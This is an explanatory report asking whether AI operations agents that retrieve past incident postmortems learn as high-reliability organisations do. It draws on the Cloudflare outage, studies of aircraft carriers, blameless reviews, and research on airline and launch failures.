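# Do AI operations agents learn from past incident postmortems as high-reliability organisations do?

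## What are postmortems, operations agents and high-reliability organisations?

A postmortem is a written account of a failure in a running computer system. It covers what happened, why, and what the people who run the system will change. Engineers write postmortems for other engineers, but companies now also supply them to operations agents, which are language models that use tools to investigate failures in running systems and sometimes repair them. During an outage, such an agent can search the postmortems from earlier ones.

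Safety researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, since the mid-1980s. They attribute these organisations' low accident rates partly to how they learn from failure. Whether an agent with a store of postmortems gets better at its job is a separate question from whether it learns as these organisations do.

### The life of an incident

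An incident is an unplanned service failure or degradation that needs a response. For example, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an incident on 18 November 2025 and published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare's engineers changed the access permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query on this database built a configuration file for the company's bot detector, and after the change the query began to return duplicate rows. The file usually held about 60 entries, and the software that loaded it could take no more than 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages.

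An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, people started investigating a minute later, and by 11:35 they had opened an incident call. In most companies, an alert like this goes first to an on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Often that person is a site reliability engineer (SRE), a role Google created in 2003. According to *The complete SRE terminology guide*, a glossary from the software company incident.io, SREs are responsible for the availability and speed of live systems and write code to automate the work of running them.

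The on-call engineer works from telemetry, the data a system emits about itself, which includes metrics and logs. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as the share of requests that end in an error. Logs are the timestamped lines that programs write as they run. The engineer may also have a runbook, a step-by-step guide to follow during an incident. A playbook is much the same, a set of reusable instructions for recognising and repairing one kind of fault.

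At first, some of Cloudflare's team wrongly suspected an attacker. The whole network kept recovering and failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error. This happened because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each run of the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the cluster it ran on. There had also been recent large attacks on the internet, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

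At 13:05 the engineers bypassed part of the failing software for two of the affected services, which reduced the damage before anyone had settled on the cause. Mitigation is action like this that restores a service whether or not anyone knows why it broke. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the configuration file was the trigger. They stopped new copies of the file at 14:24 and had a good version in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services came back at 17:06, so the time to resolution was five hours and 38 minutes, counted from the first customer errors.

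*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, divides this process into six stages: detect, triage (group the alerts and send them to whoever owns the problem), localise, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Real incidents do not always follow this order. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, began to mitigate before they had a diagnosis. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain under investigation that an operator could have acted on, and says an incident can have several. Many safety researchers doubt that an incident has a single root cause. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 illustrates why. Microsoft (2026) attributed it to a hidden Windows defect that took effect when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams and the North American daily peak coincided. Without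 the defect, that combination would have been within normal limits.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took to mitigate or resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a recurrence. Google's teams write one after events such as data loss or downtime beyond a set threshold. Senior engineers review the draft, and the finished document goes into a repository of past incidents. Postmortems should also be blameless, which means that they focus on the conditions behind people's actions and that nobody is punished for reporting errors. Cloudflare's postmortem ends with four follow-up steps, including stricter checks on the company's own configuration files and more switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once. None of the steps concerns the permissions change that set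 off the outage, so the engineers in effect treated that change as ordinary and set out to repair the system that failed because of it.

Besides the repository, an agent may be able to search other company records, such as support tickets and logs of its own earlier investigations. Its incident history may contain any mixture of these. Results obtained with one kind of record may not hold for another, since an agent's log of its own tool calls is very different from a postmortem that several engineers have debated.

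### Operations agents

Automation in operations is older than language models. A script might restart a server whenever its memory use passes 90 per cent, whatever filled the memory. An operations agent instead chooses each step based on the last result. If response times are slow, it can check where requests spend their time, and if two services look suspicious, it can check which changed most recently. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, says current tools inspect alerts, form hypotheses, query telemetry, compare the findings with recent deployments, and even carry out the fix.

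Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic when it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a persistent state of the investigation, repeated choice of what to observe or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. Few systems in the research literature can change a live service. Of the 22 that the survey audited, 14 were copilots, which advise while a human chooses and executes every action. Six could run their own queries but change nothing. Only two could make changes, both within tight limits, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

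Commercial products go further, at least by their makers' accounts. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on a December 2026 release from NeuBird in which an agent acts as incident commander, normally the person who directs the response, and brings in humans when it needs their judgement. Many organisations are more cautious. In a survey by PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, 44 per cent of organisations required human involvement when AI repairs systems that customers use.

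Estimates of how many companies use such agents vary considerably. In October, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, 62 per cent of whom frequently rely on agents to work out why systems broke. Yet in LogicMonitor's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), only 18 per cent of respondents said their organisation had already implemented agents, while another 38 per cent said it planned to within twelve months. In August, *SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) covered a third survey, of 919 IT leaders, in which half of the SRE respondents used AI tools for automated incident response.

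Much of the gap probably comes from the surveys' wording. An engineer who asks a coding assistant about a crash is using an agent, even if the employer has never "implemented" one. This happens easily because general tools are now good enough. *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), a post from CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines), argues that the coding agents engineers already have can investigate a Kubernetes system. The surveys also come from companies that sell monitoring software (Splunk ran the first, Dynatrace the third). Use is clearly common in late 2026, but nobody has a firm figure.

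The surveys are even weaker evidence that the agents help. A large majority of Splunk's respondents said agents let them spot problems sooner, while 14 per cent said recovery had slowed. More than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right.

An agent gets hold of old postmortems through retrieval. Software searches the incident history, selects a few items and places them in the model's input, alongside the alert and the telemetry. The model itself stays as it was. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and on the text it receives, and retrieval changes only the text. A formula from Zhao and colleagues makes the difference easy to see. With some of its terms merged, it gives an agent's next decision $d$ as

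$$d \sim \pi(E, K, A)$$

where $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent decides. $E$ is the state of the investigation: what the agent has observed so far, which causes it still considers possible, and which services depend on which. $K$ is operational knowledge, which includes runbooks and incident history, and $A$ covers the tools and permissions that the agent has. Retrieval acts on $K$. Retraining the model would alter $\pi$.

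So the experience is kept in the store. If the search misses the relevant postmortem, the agent works on the outage as though nobody had written one. But a company can replace the model with a newer one and keep everything in the store. NeuBird similarly pairs general-purpose models with software that maps in real time how a customer's services relate to one another, rather than training a custom model.

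### High-reliability organisations

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, for example, jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. The crew is young and largely inexperienced, yet disasters are rare.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent considerable time aboard several aircraft carriers before writing *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, and were struck by the crew turnover. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, yet the ship still performs at a high level, so the knowledge that keeps the deck safe has to outlast the people who hold it. This is one reason the comparison with agents is tempting. An agent's model starts every incident with the same weights, so anything specific it uses from last month's outage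 has to come from outside those weights.

It is hard to say how much of the Navy's safety record comes from learning. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes Navy figures showing that accidents destroyed 776 naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But those are counts, not rates, and the Navy also introduced angled flight decks and new landing systems in the postwar decades.

Researchers do not agree on which organisations count as high-reliability. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, acknowledges that there is no shared definition and that most studies begin by picking organisations the researchers already think are reliable, or ought to be. The chapter does give six criteria that Rochlin proposed in 1993. One is that a high-reliability organisation is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because it fears that its first error will leave it no chance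 to try again. Most software companies fit this criterion badly. Cloudflare, for example, could apologise, publish an account and carry on after its network failed for most of its core traffic for about three hours.

Software engineers have nevertheless borrowed from safety practice. Google traces blameless reviews to healthcare and avionics, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on Google's adoption of safety engineering.

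### Three meanings of improvement

The claim that postmortems improve an agent's work could mean that the agent handles recurring faults faster. A recurring fault is one whose cause is already in the incident history. Suppose an oversized configuration file brought down Cloudflare's network again. An agent that retrieved the 2025 postmortem would have the cause, the misleading symptoms and the repair in its input, and it might save much of the two hours that passed before engineers were confident that the file was the cause. Zhao and colleagues agree that recognising a known failure takes less work than diagnosing it from scratch, but they class this use of history as an input to the search for the fault, not as evidence of learning.

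Improving the diagnosis of novel faults is much harder. No old postmortem contains the cause, so any help has to come from something more general, such as a lesson about which changes to check first. Past incidents can also mislead. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes models as excellent at reading logs and traces but still poor at telling causation from correlation. An old incident with similar symptoms gives them another correlation to mistake for a cause. People can make the same mistake, as Cloudflare's engineers did when their knowledge of the recent attacks misled them.

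Another hope is that postmortems will lead to fewer incidents, which high-reliability organisations are known for. An agent that reads postmortems only during an outage cannot achieve this, because the outage has already begun. Preventing incidents requires someone to change the system. A second Google chapter titled *Postmortem Culture* describes an incident that recurred in similar form three years later and did far less damage, because engineers had carried out the actions from the first postmortem. This work competes for time with a team's other tasks, and Google's incident management guide describes teams weighing postmortem actions against new features. An agent might do some of this work, but it is a different job from diagnosis.

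The answer may differ for each of these aims, so the sections that follow treat them separately. An agent could halve the time taken to resolve recurring faults while the number of outages stayed the same. Progress on one aim can also make results on the other look worse, because a company that thoroughly repairs the causes of its incidents will have fewer recurring faults left for an agent to recognise.

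The line between recurring and novel faults is also less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how a fault is described. In August 2026 GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, had an outage of almost eight hours. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, recognised the familiar pattern of saturation, in which some component runs out of capacity. In this case, an automatic scaling policy was based on the limits of a main service but not those of the helper process that ran beside it. The fault was an old one if described as saturation, but it may well have been new if described as a scaling policy that left out a helper process. Any test of agents on "recurring" faults therefore depends on how specifically its designers describe them.

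## How does a high-reliability organisation turn a failure into changed practice?

In a high-reliability organisation, people report small failures early, someone investigates them, and the organisation changes its equipment, rules or training as a result. Most accounts of how this works go back to fieldwork that began in 1984. The researchers wanted to know why certain organisations doing dangerous work so rarely had serious accidents, and were not studying failure reviews.

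### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually produce a serious accident, however careful their operators are. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few hazardous organisations were doing much better than this argument suggested. They first chose to study the US air traffic control system, the grid operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two aircraft carriers, and later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant (Bourrier, 2011, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*).

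Roberts recalls that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use, because both require the researcher to know roughly what is going on already. Instead, over three years, a team of three senior researchers joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time to watch the work. One might work on the deck while another observed the bridge and the third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the ship's tower.

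The group did not plan to give advice. It also had no accident-prone organisation to compare its sites with, so it could describe what these organisations did but not show which habits kept them safe. According to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022), La Porte himself later warned that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient. He also warned that other organisations could not simply adopt them, though many have still tried.

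### Five principles

They usually try to adopt a list of five principles. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who joined the research, drew up the list from the Berkeley findings with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others. The principles share what Weick and Sutcliffe call mindfulness, which means noticing small departures from what one expected and acting on them before they grow.

The first principle is preoccupation with failure. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) defines this as treating any lapse as a symptom of something wrong with the whole system, and studying near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Berkeley group found that people were unusually willing to report errors and that their organisations rewarded them for it. The carriers also kept a written record of past failures in the Navy's flight manuals, which Rochlin and colleagues call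 "the book of historical errors" because they forbid actions that have ended badly before. The manuals contain much less guidance on how to do the job well.

Reluctance to simplify is the principle most relevant to the use of old incidents. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's ideas from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, gives the example of Diablo Canyon, where staff reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor worked out on paper every way the plant could fail. Weick and Sutcliffe add that people in such an organisation worry when an event looks like something they have seen before, since a surface likeness may hide a difference that matters. Their counterexample is the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003 debris struck its left wing 82 seconds into the launch, and NASA's managers classed the event as "almost in-family", meaning they thought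 they largely understood it. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to the work as it happens. While aircraft land on a carrier, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once. This sounds like chatter to an outsider, and experienced crew hardly follow the words, but they react almost instantly to anything that does not fit the routine. They listen, for example, for the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing jet. Separate teams set the gear's four engines by hand to suit each aircraft's weight and speed, two stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

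Commitment to resilience starts from the assumption that some errors will get through. The carriers prepared for this partly by running units below full capacity, so that one unit could take over another's work without being overloaded. Many officers could also do several jobs besides their own.

The last principle, deference to expertise, lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank, though the ordinary hierarchy returns on quiet days. Anyone on a carrier's flight deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so when something looks dangerous. Superiors may review or criticise a wrong call but do not punish it, and they often publicly congratulate someone who made the right one.

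Organisations can lose these practices. According to an article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003), the US submarine Greeneville lost its culture of reliability within hours, when a sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between high-reliability theory and present practice in air traffic control, one of the original research sites.

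### From a report to a change

The principles describe habits of attention, and an organisation can have all of them and still change nothing. In *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, Drupsteen-Sint (2014) sets out thirteen steps, in five phases, for turning an event into a new rule or a redesigned part.

1. **Acquiring information.** Someone reports the event, and someone enters it into a system so that the organisation keeps it.
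2. **Investigation and analysis.** Investigators decide how deeply to look, establish the facts and work out the direct and underlying causes.
3. **Planning.** The organisation ranks the causes, drafts recommendations, chooses among them and turns the chosen ones into specific actions.
4. **Intervening.** People carry out the actions and monitor them.
5. **Evaluating.** Someone checks whether the actions worked, and then whether the learning process itself did.

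Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at one step weakens every later step. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) gives an example from the chemical industry. In June 1997 the drive shaft blew out of a valve at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, and the escaping gas exploded. Valves of this type had failed in a similar way several times before, at Deer Park and at other Shell plants. Federal investigators concluded that the company had not adequately identified the lessons from those failures, shared them or put them into practice.

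Drupsteen-Sint studied where ordinary Dutch companies fail to learn from incidents. In a survey, 303 safety professionals from seven sectors said the process was weakest in its first and last stages, reporting and evaluation. Companies that did evaluate their actions sometimes checked only whether someone had carried them out, and seldom whether they had made a repeat less likely. Focus groups at seven companies instead identified problems between those stages, where actions from investigations, audits and earlier incidents competed for the same time and money, and the quick ones tended to win. These are people's judgements of their own employers, and the companies had no special claim to reliability. The results therefore show where learning tends to fail in ordinary companies, which are probably a more useful comparison for a software firm.

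Most of the companies had a written procedure for most of the steps, but practice often differed from it. Drupsteen-Sint describes this using the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between what people say they do (espoused theory) and what actually guides them (theory-in-use). A folder of completed postmortems is good evidence of what people say they do. A postmortem covers an incident only up to the third phase, the list of planned actions. The repairs and the check on whether they worked come after the engineers have filed it, and may never happen.

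### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Argyris and Schön also distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an action but keep the goals and rules that produced it, from double-loop learning, in which they change the goals, rules or design themselves. A case that Weick and Sutcliffe describe in detail shows the difference, because both kinds of learning were possible.

On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew in New Mexico began a planned burn of 300 acres of Bandelier National Monument to clear fuel that could feed a larger fire. The burn boss, who was in charge, had rated the job's complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the National Park Service's scale of 1, 3 and 5. The wrong scale was on the internet, and none of five federal agencies had noticed. The burn was rated low to moderate, when the correct scale would have given moderate to high. The burn boss was not qualified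 to run a high-complexity burn.

By midnight half the crew was exhausted, and the burn boss sent them down the mountain. At three in the morning he asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters, but the dispatcher could not approve the request until a supervisor arrived at seven. At half past seven, dispatch told him it would release a crew only if he declared that the fire had escaped. He replied that he was trying to stop it from escaping. The fire escaped that afternoon, and two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The damage came to a billion dollars.

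A single-loop response would be to post the right scale and train burn bosses to use it. This would be well worth doing because it would prevent the same mistake. But the planners had worked out their ratings weeks in advance, and no policy required anyone to check them again on the day. The dispatchers also read their rules as letting them send help only after the failure that the help was supposed to prevent. Changing either arrangement would be double-loop learning, and it would protect later burns whose planners had used the right scale but had bad luck with the wind.

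Drupsteen-Sint argues that organisations need both kinds of learning, but that double-loop learning prevents a wider range of incidents. It is also harder to achieve. The dispatch rule, for example, was partly about who paid, so an investigator who questioned it would also be questioning another department's budget. Software companies face the same choice on a smaller scale. After its 2025 outage, Cloudflare could have just corrected the query that produced duplicate rows. It also planned stricter checks on its own configuration files, no longer assuming that a file from inside the company is safe to load.

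Argyris and Schön also named a third kind of change, deutero-learning, which is learning how to learn. An organisation attempts this in the final step of Drupsteen-Sint's cycle, when it examines its own reviews.

### What blamelessness is for

The person who made an error often knows the most about it. If they might lose their job for describing what happened, they have a good reason to keep quiet, and learning from the error stops at the first step. In a blameless review, the organisation gives up punishment in exchange for information.

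Aviation made this trade after an accident that a report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

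The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it passes reports on. The regulator does not use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

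A 2001 Danish law allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It gave people in aviation confidentiality and immunity for reporting incidents, and made it an offence not to report them. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, records that the country's air traffic control provider received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone, but Danish controllers had probably left many incidents unreported in the earlier year.

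John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued against punishing engineers for outages in his 2012 essay for software engineers, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. When a company punishes an engineer, he argued, others stop telling managers the details of their work. Managers then understand less about how that work gets done, and further errors become more likely, which starts the cycle again. At Etsy, engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage instead gave a full account of what they did and when, what they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. The aim was to find out why the action had made sense to them at the time, because it would probably make sense to other competent engineers too.

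The postmortem chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* book advises reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It also describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer immediately reversed the change, which prevented a much longer outage, and later recounted the episode at a company-wide meeting, where thousands of colleagues and the founders applauded. Crew on the flight deck are likewise congratulated in public for stopping a launch.

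Allspaw argues that engineers who are not punished are still accountable, because they owe an honest account and help in teaching everyone else. That can be more demanding than a reprimand. Customers who lost money, or the family of a patient who died, may still want more than a document, and a careless engineer might learn that carelessness goes unpunished. But punishment does little to change the conditions that led to the error, which will still be there for the next person. The immunity also has limits, as the exclusions in the American scheme show.

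Those limits are hard to set. Many organisations say they want a just culture, one that tolerates honest mistakes and punishes only negligence or worse. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that the line between the two is a judgement people make, usually after the event, when they already know how badly things turned out. He therefore thinks the important question is who gets to draw it. If a company calls its reviews blameless but lets an angry executive decide each case, it offers its engineers very little immunity, and they will decide whether to speak up by looking at what happened to the last person who did.

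Removing fear is not enough either. Dutch employees also kept quiet because reporting meant extra work, because nobody told them what came of earlier reports, or because managers seemed to want both few incidents and many reports. Sujan (2017), in *High Reliability Organisations*, finds similar reasons in British health care, where staff also struggle with awkward reporting software and some doctors regard reporting as a job for nurses. The National Health Service still collects an enormous number of reports, but Sujan argues that it has put too much effort into counting and sorting them, when people learn from incidents mainly by discussing them.

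### Perrow's and Sagan's objection

Perrow's argument implies that even an organisation with plenty of honest reports can learn only so much from them. He was concerned with systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand at the time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly, with little slack to absorb it. In a system with both properties, several minor faults will eventually combine to defeat all the safeguards. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a small local problem became a crisis because the operators had a mistaken picture of what the reactor was doing. Reviewing such an accident helps an organisation guard against that combination of faults, but the next accident is likely to involve a different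 one.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the many near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. In Cooke's summary, Sagan gives four reasons why organisations learn less than they should: the causes of an incident are often ambiguous; investigations take place in a political setting, where some findings are more welcome than others; people cover up mistakes; and departments or rival organisations keep secrets from one another. New techniques of analysis would not fix the politics, the cover-ups or the secrecy.

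The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 fits this description well. The seals that failed had already given trouble in nine earlier incidents. The reporting had worked, but the presidential commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which designed the seals, had responded adequately to internal warnings. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation, as defenders of the theory can point out. But if they could exclude every organisation after its accident, no evidence could count against the theory.

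Wider tests have not settled the matter. Cooke describes a 2001 study of 36 oil refineries in which the more complex plants tended to spill hazardous material more often, as Perrow would expect, but injury rates did not rise significantly with complexity. The study did not measure how well each refinery was organised for reliability, so it could not test the rival theory. Its data also depended on incident reporting, and a refinery that reports incidents poorly will look safer than it is.

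The high-reliability school's main reply to Perrow is that aircraft carriers and air traffic control also have his two properties, complexity and tight coupling, and have found ways to cope. Roberts argued that continuous training and direct sources of information help with complexity, and that redundancy and constant bargaining between units help with tight coupling. The school also denies ever promising perfection. Rochlin worried that the label "high reliability" suggested a fixed standard and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". Weick and Sutcliffe say that errors happen in these organisations but do not disable them. According to Bourrier, Sagan was the first to present the two theories as opposites, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

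Cooke argues that although incidents are inevitable, an organisation can prevent disasters by learning from the long run of smaller incidents that usually precedes them. He also warns that a reporting system can collapse if it receives more incidents than people can investigate.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Thirty safe years cannot refute the claim that an accident will eventually happen, and an accident does not show that earlier learning was useless. Sagan's point is the more troubling one for postmortems because it does not depend on exotic technology. Any company has departments that would rather not appear in the account of an outage, and whatever their engineers leave out will also be missing from the postmortems that an operations agent searches.

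### Training, redundancy and slack

Even where reviews work well, they explain only part of these organisations' safety. Dekker and colleagues report that operators thought of safety as something they did every day and hardly defined it as the avoidance of error. Past errors mostly supplied the stories they told about safety. This contradicted the Berkeley researchers' initial assumption that operators judged how safe they were mainly by errors and incidents.

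Aircraft carrier crews spent much of their time practising. Rochlin and colleagues describe a carrier as one huge school, in which nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. Before each deployment, the crew spends many weeks handling gradually larger numbers of aircraft. When the Navy shortened this period by two weeks on one ship to save money, the crew had to finish its training in the middle of a difficult exercise. They succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

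The rest was spare capacity, which costs money every day and looks wasteful until something breaks. The carriers had backup equipment and people who were "just watching" somebody else's work. Civil air traffic control rules left room for error, such as a five-mile gap between aircraft. An incident review can recommend margins like these, but someone has to keep funding them long after people have forgotten the incident.

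Knowledge on the carriers also spread mostly through people. Long-serving petty officers moved between similar ships, officers brought experience from earlier postings, and people passed on lessons as "sea stories". Little of the process was written down, and no two carriers were quite alike, so crews had to learn even how to park the aircraft partly by trial and error. The Navy did have many manuals, training guides and standard procedures, but one senior chief said of them that "you have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it".

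## Does reviewing past failures improve later performance?

People who discuss a task in a structured review just after finishing it usually do it better the next time. It is much harder to show that an organisation has fewer accidents because it studied its earlier ones. Researchers have looked for this effect in airlines, rocket launches, drug companies and hospitals, where failure records go back years. None of these studies involved AI agents, and hardly any of the research covers software.

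### Airlines

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997 to find out whether an airline learns more from similar errors or from varied ones. Similar errors might be easier to learn from because they repeat the same lesson, but varied errors might force people to look harder for the causes.

The researchers took the causes of each accident and incident from official reports and sorted them into 23 categories. Some events had a single cause. In 1995 severe turbulence seriously injured a Delta flight attendant who had not sat down when the pilot warned everyone to. Others had many. Investigators listed six causes for a 1997 Southwest accident, including birds in an engine, a badly handled rejected take-off and an evacuation that a flight attendant ordered without telling the captain. Haunschild and Sullivan measured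 variety with the formula

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{23} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes that fall in category $i$. If every cause is of one kind, $H$ is zero. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error give 0.64, while one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error give 1.10.

They calculated this score over each airline's previous three years, giving the most weight to the latest year, and compared it with the airline's accident and incident rate the following year. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its past errors. On average, airlines had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in the variety of causes of an airline's past errors went with about 1.7 fewer, a reduction of roughly 40 per cent. The same increase in the number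 of past errors went with only 0.2 fewer, and that association was no longer statistically significant once the model included variety across events.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. A pilot at the airline had an accident after deciding to take off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to put the drive covers back on a plane's engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline eventually traced both the pilot's bad decision and the crew's lapse of memory to its emphasis on leaving on time. The executive said it had looked that deeply only because the two accidents were so different. A search that returned only the incidents most like the current one would leave out such contrasting cases.

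The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft, and disappeared among the large major carriers. The major carriers' accident rates fell instead as the whole industry accumulated miles, which could reflect better technology, new regulations or lessons from other airlines' accidents. Past errors of one type were associated with fewer later errors of the same type only among accidents that had a single cause.

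Haunschild and Sullivan never observed a review, so they inferred learning from the falling rates. They also acknowledge biases in the reports. For instance, pilot errors fell after varied accidents, but perhaps only because investigators had become less inclined to blame the pilot. Airlines with more past errors also tended to have more varied ones (the correlation was 0.82), which makes it hard to separate the effects of number and variety.

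### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated how the chance of a failed launch depended on the organisation's earlier successes and failures, and found that organisations learned more from failures and retained those lessons longer. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes.

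Launch organisations did much worse at learning from near misses and small failures. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation at launch, and because the mission succeeded, NASA barely investigated. The next year the same kind of event destroyed Columbia, and investigators held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. High-reliability organisations are supposed to study near misses as closely as accidents, but if these results are right, most launch organisations did not.

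However, these results may be wrong. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that the usual statistical model in this field finds learning even in random data. The model predicts each outcome from running totals of the organisation's successes and failures, and Madsen and Desai used both totals.

The model can show a benefit from past failures even when nobody has learned from them. Suppose a rocket fails at random one time in a hundred, and its launches are grouped by how many failures came before them. Every group except perhaps the last ends with a failure, which comes when the group's count of successes is at its highest, so accumulated successes appear to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate is not rising, so the model offsets this false trend with a false benefit from each failure. In one of Bennett and Snyder's simulated data sets,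 each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by three percentage points, although the true chance was one per cent throughout.

Running totals also drift in a way that makes the usual significance tests unreliable, so these false effects pass far more often than the one time in twenty that the tests are designed to allow.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the model on 41,704 real liver transplants, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. The results showed strong learning from failure. When they assigned the deaths at random among the same transplants, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

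For a fairer test, they dropped the running totals and asked whether a patient was safer if the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. In data on more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was instead about 0.7 percentage points higher; the average risk was 1.1 per cent. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, had no clear relation to the outcome.

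This test could easily miss slow learning. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them cover roughly three months. A surgeon might change a habit in that time, but a hospital might not be able to get new equipment or set up a new training course.

Bennett and Snyder's paper won the 2026 best paper award from Strategy Science, the journal that published it. They did not rerun the launch study, and they note that extra variables in a real study may weaken the false effect, so Madsen and Desai could still be correct. But Madsen and Desai's figures are no longer good evidence that failure teaches more than success. Bennett and Snyder also list the airline study among those with a similar design. It looks less exposed to the problem because it used a three-year window instead of a lifetime total, and its main finding concerns the variety of past errors, not their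 number.

### Forgetting

Even real learning may not last. The airline model fitted best when it excluded events more than three years old and gave less weight to the older events within that period. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that organisations swing between focusing on safety and on other goals, and that a serious error pushes them back towards safety.

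The researchers developed the idea from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies that had introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They counted an error as serious if, for example, a company had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a boxed warning to its label. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error. Those 48 companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. Their caution later faded and they turned back to other goals, which according to the researchers led to further errors. Polidoro said no company in the sample had managed to focus equally on safety and other goals.

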